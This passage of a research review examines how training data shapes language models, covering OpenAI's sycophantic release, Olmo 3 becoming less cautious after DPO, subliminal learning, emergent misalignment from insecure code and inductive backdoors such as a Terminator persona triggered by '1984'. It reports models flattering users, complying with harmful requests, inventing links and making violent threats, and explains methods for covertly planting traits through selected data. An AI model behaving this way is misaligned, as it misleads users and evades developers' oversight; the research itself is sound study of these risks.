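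OpenAI did establish that its checks had missed the problem. Its offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare the results, people seemed to like it. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn such ratings was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

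The cause is less certain because neither account describes retraining the model with one of the changes left out to find out how much each contributed. The ratings may have been the main cause, or they may have been harmless until OpenAI gave them too much weight relative to its other signals.

Someone reading the ratings one at a time would have found little to object to. A thumbs-up for an encouraging reply accurately records that a user liked it, but doesn't show how much weight the rating will have in training. The expert testers were better placed to notice a tendency because they spent a long time talking to the finished model.

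OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try new models early. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, including problems with personality, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

### Olmo 3 becomes safer, then less safe

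Unlike OpenAI, the research institute Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its model Olmo 3, so outsiders can rerun the training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares the values of the 7-billion-parameter chat model after each of five training stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on reasoning examples, fine-tuning on instructions, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning.

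Each query in the test sets two values against each other. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. An LLM judge used these as a scale to decide which value Olmo's own answer favoured more. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the judgments into a ranking of all 265 values.

Instruction fine-tuning and DPO changed the ranking most. Instruction fine-tuning raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", which makes sense because the data included examples written to teach safety. DPO then lowered those values and raised others, such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

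Much of this apparently broad change in character may be a change in one habit, how often the model refuses. For some values, the sample answer most in favour of the value was nearly always a refusal. For example, a model can show strong respect for intellectual property by declining to help copy something. A model that refuses less will therefore score lower on all these values at once, whatever its attitude to each.

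To separate the two, the researchers wrote a second test, generating queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample answers without refusals. The values that had been associated with refusal in the first test still tended to change together, though less closely, so a broader tendency towards caution may have changed too. But Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop abstract on the same work, conclude that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse. That is still a change in values, but a much narrower one than changes across 265 values suggest.

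Further experiments suggest that the balance of safer and less safe examples matters. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection did, despite the smaller number of examples. DPO on the less safe half of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF made the model even less safe than DPO on all of it. In both full datasets, the other half of the examples partly cancelled the effect.

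DPO on the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the preferred answers being much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A reviewer who checked that the safer answer was preferred in every pair would have approved the whole dataset. To catch the problem one pair at a time, the reviewer would also need to see a third answer, written by the model about to be trained.

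The starting model's existing tendencies also seem to matter. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 16,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, DPO made the model clearly more inclined to refuse. The same pairs with their original labels had a weaker and less predictable effect. Olmo had just learned to be cautious, and DPO seems to have reinforced that caution more easily than it could undo it.

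DPO itself may be part of the cause. A reader of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tentatively suggested that the problem comes from training on answers that other models wrote, and that DPO would work properly if the answers came from the model being trained or one close to it. The result with the harmlessness data is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

### Some of the pairs were plainly bad

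Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found the same loss of caution in other models. They work mainly at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks and sells tools for doing so. After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. Three of the models used Dolci, the Olmo 3 data. The largest, a Llama model, used an older preference dataset called Tulu 3, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, so the effect is not limited to one model or dataset. Goodfire had also found a harmful behaviour emerging in the earlier OLMo 2 models during DPO, again without anyone poisoning the data.

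A careful reviewer would have rejected some of the responsible pairs in Dolci. In one, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance in discreet packaging. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. A reviewer who saw only that pair could have objected to it, so its effect doesn't count as aggregate distortion. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire traced part of the loss of caution to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request.

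Such pairs could easily arise by accident. The Olmo 3 team's rule was to prefer the answer from the larger of two models. Whenever the larger model complied with a request and the smaller one refused, this rule would label compliance as better, even when the request was dangerous.

A reviewer would probably have passed other pairs. In one small group, the prompts ask for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers write the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely decline. A reviewer might find this silly but would have trouble saying why a refusal is better. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, and to add many more links, almost all of them invented, when people asked for help with sensitive subjects.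 Even if every link in the training answers had worked, a model could have learned that good answers contain links without learning which pages exist.

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of stopping a model from learning such things:

- Filtering removes the examples, or just the words, that seem to teach the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.
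- Activation steering adjusts the model's internal activity during training so that it already shows the trait and has less reason to learn it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward, replacing r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.

They first tested these methods on traits they had planted. They altered the training data for 5% of the prompts in both fine-tuning and DPO, and in one case this led the model to mention goblins in about half its answers. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but filtering out words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence than for mentions of goblins, which involve particular words.

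Reward shaping gave the most consistent results against the real loss of caution. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the improvement in general ability from DPO. Filtering could only prevent the model from learning to comply, whereas a larger λ could make it more cautious than the data alone would have. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering worked poorly when applied to the preferred answers and better when applied to the rejected ones.

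The narrower habits were harder to remove. The best method reduced all of them on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and even those remained more common than before DPO. When the researchers filtered out the questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more similar examples in the fine-tuning data from the previous stage, so DPO may have been strengthening something the model had already learned there.

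The physics questions also show that a general test can miss a specific change. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 give in far more often when a user objected. On standard sycophancy tests, though, the model already scored high before DPO and changed only slightly after it. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things, and a model can become much quicker to abandon a correct answer without changing much on a broader test.

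### What human voters reward

People compared few of the answers in Dolci, so it can't show what human judges prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which answer people had chosen.

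With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. People therefore gave some weight to agreement itself, though they didn't generally choose flattery over truth. Preference training can amplify a small advantage like this. When Sharma and colleagues selected more strongly for answers that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

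Their method could find only the features they had thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find recurring differences between answers in seven preference datasets, and a language model to describe each difference. They set aside questions with objectively correct answers and adjusted for length. The table gives some of the results.

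| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable, eco-friendly options | −34 |
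| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

LMArena voters heavily penalised refusals, often choosing toxic content instead, while HH-RLHF labellers preferred answers that turned down violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix the two datasets, which means training on contradictory preferences. The model's values about refusal may then depend on the relative sizes of the datasets, without anyone having deliberately chosen those values.

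A reviewer could object to some of these votes, such as a vote for a toxic answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, which improved the resulting reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance. But many votes against refusals are reasonable, because models also refuse harmless requests.

The sustainability result is a clearer example of a pattern that no single vote reveals. Someone planning a holiday may sensibly prefer a cheap hotel to an eco-friendly one, and a reviewer would have no reason to reject that vote. But across the dataset, answers that stressed sustainability did far worse, and a model trained on these votes could learn to avoid the subject. It is debatable whether that would be a distortion. The dataset's creators had asked a language model for answers with diverse values, so the sustainability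 answers may have lost because they raised something the user hadn't asked about.

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features caused people's choices. Responses with headings and lists may win on LMArena partly because better models use more of both. This may make little difference to the trained model, which can learn to produce lists whether or not the voters cared about them.

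### From labels to behaviour

None of this shows how a model will behave after training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either reinforcement learning or DPO. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment measured each stage separately.

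On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions. But their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and they leaked 12% more private information. Most of the change in stereotyping and accuracy came from fine-tuning the models to imitate the preferred answers, before they learned from comparisons between answers.

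The first two results may have a common cause. The ethics test described only immoral actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always right. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always wrong. A model that said "yes" more often would do better on the first test and worse on the second, even if its ethics and prejudices had not changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to agree with users. That tendency would still be unwanted, but it would be different from bigotry. It would not explain the lower accuracy, which was measured with a multiple-choice test.

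Reading the examples might not have prevented any of these changes. A reviewer could have removed the 5.7% of preferred answers that an automated detector rated as highly toxic, but toxicity was the one trait that hardly changed overall.

### When removing the likely examples changes nothing

If particular examples teach a trait, removing them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee tested this on a small version of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, with about 25,000 examples. They picked seven behaviours that had appeared or grown during fine-tuning, including refusal, bold text, left-leaning political answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. An LLM judge read every example and scored how much it might encourage each behaviour. Rosser and Lee also scored the examples using several methods based on the model's internal activity. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% for each behaviour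 and trained again.

For most of the behaviours, deleting the most suspicious examples worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the most suspicious 10% did not make the model say it less. Removing every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Refusal was the clear exception. Deleting the examples that encouraged it made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems made it refuse more.

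Reading examples one at a time, the judge did catch bad data when the fault was in individual examples. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The 6,000 examples the judge rated most suspicious included 5,837 of the bad ones, and removing them cut the rate of broadly harmful answers from 18.7% to zero.

Rosser and Lee think that most of the other behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. Olmo 3 first goes through a training stage that includes many assistant-style conversations, and fine-tuning may only bring out a character the model learned there. Their finding that fine-tuning on coding problems alone still produced left-leaning answers and a habit of presenting both sides supports this. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model that had not gone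 through that stage. The result may not hold at full scale, because their small model was a rough imitation of the published one and gave usable answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

If they are right, fine-tuning data can change how a model behaves without containing examples of the new behaviour. A reviewer checking those coding problems for political bias would have had no reason to reject any of them.

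## How can examples that never mention a trait teach it?

Rosser and Lee's coding problems probably only brought out political leanings that the model already had. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a model learns a new trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait.

### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. The main experiment uses two copies of one model. One copy, the teacher, is told to love owls and continues lists of numbers. A filter discards every output that is not a plain list in a strict format. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the instruction. The student then chooses owls much more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

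The effect did not appear when Cloud and colleagues trained another student on lists from a copy of the model that had been given no instruction, so training on numbers does not cause it by itself. They found the effect with several animals and trees, and also when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoned through maths problems instead of listing numbers.

The more worrying experiments used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and, according to Scientific American, 911. In another experiment, the teacher wrote out its reasoning, and the team kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

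Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. LLM classifiers didn't reliably detect them either. A reviewer might reject a list of numbers as an odd thing to train on, but would have no reason to reject one teacher's list and accept another's.

The lists seem to contain patterns that affect only closely related models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both were developed from the same partly trained model. A subtle hint in the lists, such as a number that people associate with owls, should work on any capable model, so hints probably don't explain the transfer.

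### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student started from the same parameters, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. This is true whatever the inputs are, so it applies even when the training examples are lists of numbers.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the teacher is an ordinary model with one vector, Δ, added to its internal activity. The student is the same ordinary model and learns its own vector, starting from zero. If Δ is small, the student's first training step points approximately along FΔ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction affects the probabilities of the next number. The inner product of Δ and FΔ is an average of squared quantities, so it can't be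 negative, and the first step therefore can't point away from Δ.

However, the first step can be closer to perpendicular to Δ than parallel to it. Suppose Δ is (1, 3), and F multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.01 because changing the second barely affects the numbers. The first step then points along (1, 0.03). Its cosine with Δ is 0.34, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Further training corrects the direction slowly. If each step closes the whole remaining gap in the first coordinate but only 1% of it in the second, the second reaches 63% of its proper value after 100 steps and 95% after 300.

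Chen and colleagues found this pattern in two real models. The first step aligned poorly with the teacher's vector, but long training on a few hundred lists recovered it almost exactly when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the numbers the teacher sampled, which introduces a small random error. Long training magnifies this error most in the directions that barely affect the numbers. In the example, the error in the second coordinate would end up ten times as large as in the first. Even with tens of thousands of lists, a student trained on sampled numbers did not get as close to the teacher's vector. A few hundred lists already contain enough information about the trait, and the additional lists mainly average out the random error.

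The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. It gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so it can't predict whether a trait will become strong enough to notice. It describes one small step of plain gradient descent, while fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with a more elaborate method. It also doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because it concerns a difference between two models' parameters, and a teacher that only has an instruction in its prompt has the same parameters as the student. Nor does it predict what will happen when the two models had different starting parameters.

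### Many weak alignments and one sum

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation, which is also the subject of the MIT lecture notes by Syla and Li. Let s be an instruction in the system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. The explanation rests on the hypothesis that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩.

Here φ turns the instruction into a vector, ψ turns the prompt and response together into another vector of the same length, and the brackets stand for their inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results). The hypothesis is strong because instructions, prompts and responses can be combined in practically endless ways. Yet vectors with about 10,000 coordinates seem to capture most of the structure. Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and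 the Theory Behind Them* that this regularity appears in many modern models and develops during pretraining.

Under this hypothesis, an instruction such as "you love owls" corresponds to a direction, v, which is the instruction's vector minus the vector for no instruction. An example's alignment with the trait is the inner product of v and the example's vector. This alignment equals the change in the response's log-probability when the instruction is added, so an alignment of 0.01 means the instruction makes the response about 1% more likely.

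Fine-tuning maximises the sum of the examples' log-probabilities. If each log-probability is the inner product of the same model vector with a vector for that example, their sum is the inner product of the model vector with the sum of the example vectors. Training therefore moves the model vector in the direction of that sum, even if no single example points that way.

Four made-up examples, each with three coordinates, show how training examples can teach a trait without mentioning it. The first coordinate represents love of owls, and the other two represent formality and length.

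| Example | Owls | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal answer | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| A casual answer | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| A long answer | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| A short answer | 0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Someone reading these examples one at a time would see that some are formal and some casual, some long and some short. When the examples are added together, those differences cancel and only the slight leaning towards owls in each one remains. Ten thousand such examples would add up to 100 in the owl direction, as much as 100 examples that were only about owls.

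Real examples don't cancel so neatly, but in 10,000 dimensions exact cancellation isn't necessary. A vector of length 1 that points in a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.01 or −0.01 with any given trait. If 10,000 such examples are chosen at random, their alignments mostly cancel and typically total about 1 or −1. If they are all chosen from the half with positive alignments, their alignments average 0.008 and total 80. But half of all ordinary examples have positive alignments, so a positive alignment is no reason to reject an example. The cover letters had the same problem, but a developer who thought of flattery could count it, whereas here there may be no visible feature to count.

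The number lists are a special case of this account. A teacher following an instruction produces responses that are, on average, more likely with the instruction than without it. Its lists therefore align positively with the trait on average, even though they never mention owls.

Syla and Li state two more assumptions needed to get from alignment to behaviour. The first is that fine-tuning changes the model's default vector much more than it changes the vectors for prompts and responses. The second is that different models have roughly the same vectors for prompts and responses, which implies that a trait can pass between unrelated models. Shetty describes a theorem for preference data that relies on similar assumptions. Under this theorem, training on suitably chosen pairs changes the model's preferences in ways that correlate with the changes the instruction would have caused, and the correlation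 stays above a fixed level. However, that correlation may still be too weak to change what the model usually does.

### Traits from real, unaltered preference pairs

This account predicts that an ordinary preference dataset contains subsets that teach all sorts of unrelated traits. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2.5, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. They used OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to find pairs in which an instruction would slightly strengthen the preference for the winning answer. They removed pairs openly related to the target trait, then trained other models on a subset of the rest without rewriting any answers or changing any labels.

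They tried three kinds of trait and tested the trained models without any instruction:

- For a love of a particular animal, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal. They then counted how often it appeared in 1,000 answers to ten general-knowledge prompts. Asked about household budgets, one trained model warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.
- For a habit of answering in another language, they kept only English pairs. The model trained on the subset for Spanish answered in Spanish.
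- For an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity, an LLM judge counted misaligned answers to various prompts. One trained model recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives.

The language result is the hardest to attribute to leftover clues in the text, because it is easy to check whether an answer is in English. The ruler's answer is weaker evidence by itself, because the prompt invited role-play by asking the model how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom.

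The chosen subsets also worked on models other than the one that chose the pairs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found subsets of Tulu 2.5 that made models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effects again carried over to different models. Sycophancy matters more to a developer than a love of elephants because it is a common fault and can be hard to notice.

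The Tulu subsets are the most difficult data so far for per-example review. A saboteur who tilts the cover-letter labels has to reverse some honest choices, which a record of the original labels would expose. In the Tulu subsets, every pair and label is original, so a reviewer who had approved the full dataset would have to approve each pair in a subset too.

Preference data suit this kind of selection better than demonstrations do. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are less varied and tend to point towards some other behaviour, which competes with the hidden one. In a preference pair, the relevant vector is the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and these differences point in many more directions.

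A developer could choose such a subset by accident, by using a quality filter that happened to favour pairs aligned with an unwanted trait. The experiments don't show how often this happens. The rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's DPO stage, which a count of visible agreement would not have predicted, may be a related case.

### Steering vectors and entangled tokens

The log-linear account describes probabilities but not what happens inside the network. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked inside two models that had learned from number lists. A steering vector is a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. The researchers estimated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in activity with and without the instruction. Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector.

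Blank and colleagues then tested whether these vectors cause the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student learned almost nothing about the trait, even though the instruction was still in the teacher's prompt. When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the student learned the trait. Reversing the student's change along its learned vector removed more than half of the new behaviour. They acknowledge that this leaves a sizeable part of the effect unexplained.

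Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, they found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly each vector could shift the original model and how much a student learned from the lists. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and students didn't learn to like those animals. A model apparently needs a usable internal direction for a trait before number lists can teach it that trait. Syla and Li similarly describe subliminal effects as bringing out tendencies that the model already has.

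Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose a different explanation, token entanglement, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A model's vocabulary contains many more tokens than its final layer has dimensions, so unrelated tokens have to share directions. Making "owl" more likely can therefore make a certain number more likely too, and training on that number can make "owl" more likely.

A constructed experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this. The experiment gave a teacher model a favourite digit and measured how much of the preference leaked into a student model. The paper reports no leakage through output vectors that did not overlap with those of neighbouring numbers. Among vectors that did overlap, more overlap generally meant a stronger effect on the student.

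Other evidence suggests that entanglement is at most part of the explanation. In the original experiments, shuffling the numbers within each list removed most of the effect, which should not happen if particular numbers are responsible. Blank and colleagues mention later work in which students still acquired the trait after training only on tokens not entangled with it. They also point out that a student that has acquired a preference for cats never names cats when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more probable, that answer would have become more common.

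*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested entanglement in models that had no extra training. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the similarity between an animal's output vector and a number's correlated at 0.19 with how strongly a prompt about the number brought out the animal. In the 70-billion version, the correlation was 0.11. Two small Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits, did not show the expected link between animals and numbers. Because these tests used prompts, they can't establish what happens during training, but they make it unlikely that the same words and numbers are linked in every model.

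The steering and log-linear accounts fit together fairly well, since both treat a trait as a direction and training as movement along it. They seem to conflict on whether traits can pass between unrelated models, and the kind of data may explain the difference. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has some effects related to its meaning and others peculiar to one model. Strictly filtering number lists removes the effects related to meaning but leaves the model-specific ones. Ordinary prose can also carry faint associations that many models share. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports such transfers between model families, with normal-looking text making models more positive about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. A developer therefore can't rely on using a different model from the one that wrote the data as protection.

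### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are the most sceptical about the number lists. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After LoRA training on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters.

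The system prompt also had a large effect. The table gives results at rank 32, showing the share of answers that mentioned wolves by the system prompt used in training and testing.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

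The model trained with ChatGPT's prompt talked about wolves almost constantly when tested with that prompt and hardly ever when tested with Qwen's. A tester who used only Qwen's prompt would have concluded that the training had done nothing. The figures of about 19% in the last column probably reflect that column's prompt, since they are nearly the same whichever of the other two prompts the model was trained with.

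"Artifact" now looks too strong a word, at least for the dependence on rank. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but small add-ons need larger steps. When the learning rate is tuned for each rank and there is enough data, preferences for animals transfer at every rank. They also transfer under full fine-tuning, though this can take up to a million lists. Variety matters more than repetition. At high ranks, two passes over 25,800 different lists produced a stronger effect than 40 passes over 10,000. For reasons nobody has explained, the dependence on rank reverses with selected preference pairs, where larger add-ons pick up more of the trait.

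The training method also matters. Blank and colleagues produced the effect in language models with Adam, a common method that scales each parameter's update separately, but not with plain gradient descent. This fits poorly with the theorem, which is about plain gradient descent. They think a few parameters with very large gradients drown out the weak signal unless something restrains them. Another group reported the effect with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it. Results for individual models also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues saw one in its 8-billion-parameter version.

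Some traits are harder to transmit than others. The original team failed to pass on a tendency to seek wealth. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of producing ordinary-looking demonstrations with unexpected effects. The two methods based on subliminal learning worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviours. Methods that searched directly for effective data succeeded more consistently. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the resulting datasets predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. So what data will teach can be hard to see in ordinary-looking demonstrations as well as in lists of numbers.

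Paraphrasing the prompts, or mixing in lists from several teachers, suppresses most of the effect, and ordinary training data are usually a mixture. But a failed transfer doesn't show that the data are harmless. Hu and colleagues could work out the teacher's trait from some datasets that had no effect on the student. When they changed only how the student trained, for example by updating just the part of the model that represents individual tokens, some students that had shown no effect began to acquire the trait. A dataset that passes a test with one training method may therefore still change a model trained another way.

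## Can harmless or accurate examples combine into a harmful lesson?

A list of numbers has no meaning for a reviewer to judge, but models also learn unexpected lessons from examples that anyone can understand. The best-known case is insecure code, the same kind of data that corrupted one of Cloud and colleagues' teacher models.

### From insecure code to threats

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it harmful in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. In each training example, a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous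 medical advice.

Most of the answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions, but chose those questions after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

The original study had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. This suggests that the model learned from what the code implied about the assistant, since an assistant that supplies flawed code for a lesson is helping the user, while one that hides the flaw is betraying the user's trust. The second control now looks weaker, because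 Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, does give harmful answers when the test prompt also mentions an educational purpose.

A competent reviewer could reject every one of these examples of insecure code, so this isn't a case of harmless examples combining into a harmful lesson. A reviewer who let them through would likely have underestimated the harm, expecting the model to learn only careless programming. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", and the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

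The harm does not always spread like this. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models, each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three others were worse in only one run. In the larger of the two susceptible models, the harm appeared only after the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Training on the same examples can therefore produce bad code with or without the wider harm, depending on the model, the run and the length of training.

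Some of this may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will later answer badly. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that in five models, the rate at which a persona appears within the training topic is often regularly related to the rate outside it. Sycophancy spread almost one for one across the four pairs of topics compared. A developer needs access to the model to make either prediction, and must train it first to make the second.

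### Ninety facts about one man

In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which the examples had no such flaws. One dataset consisted of 90 attributes that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each attribute, such as a liking for Wagner's music, is harmless and also fits other people. A model fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes the study's abstract.

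Several facts can together identify one person even if none of them does so alone. Suppose each fact is true of one person in ten, and the facts are independent. Two of them would fit one person in a hundred, and ten would fit one in ten billion, which is more people than are alive today. Real biographical facts aren't independent, so it would take more than ten, but the dataset had 90. A reviewer who saw only the answer about Wagner would have no reason to reject it, and the same is true of each of the other 89.

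Another dataset contained 208 outdated bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). GPT-4.1 trained on them began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A birdwatcher might have marked the names as old-fashioned, but would probably not have expected them to change the model's answers about inventions. A reader's comment on the Schneier post offers a plausible explanation. The model had already been trained on a lot of text by people from the 19th century, and probably none by anyone who sounds Victorian only when naming birds. Behaving like a 19th-century speaker in general may therefore be a simpler change than using old names only for birds.

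The third experiment uses the data that is hardest for a reviewer to catch. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator. It inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from what it had already learned about the films, so a reviewer who read the entire dataset would have found only benevolent goals.

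Results can vary greatly between runs. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the bird experiment with two small open-weight models. They put the name Michael before each request that received an outdated bird name, and other names before requests that received a current one. In three runs with 5,000 examples, 8% of them outdated, the share of answers to Michael that showed a 19th-century persona ranged from 16.0% to 80.5%. The researchers found their LLM judge lenient, so all these figures may be too high, but leniency would not explain a fivefold difference between runs.

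### Economics lessons that change views on crime

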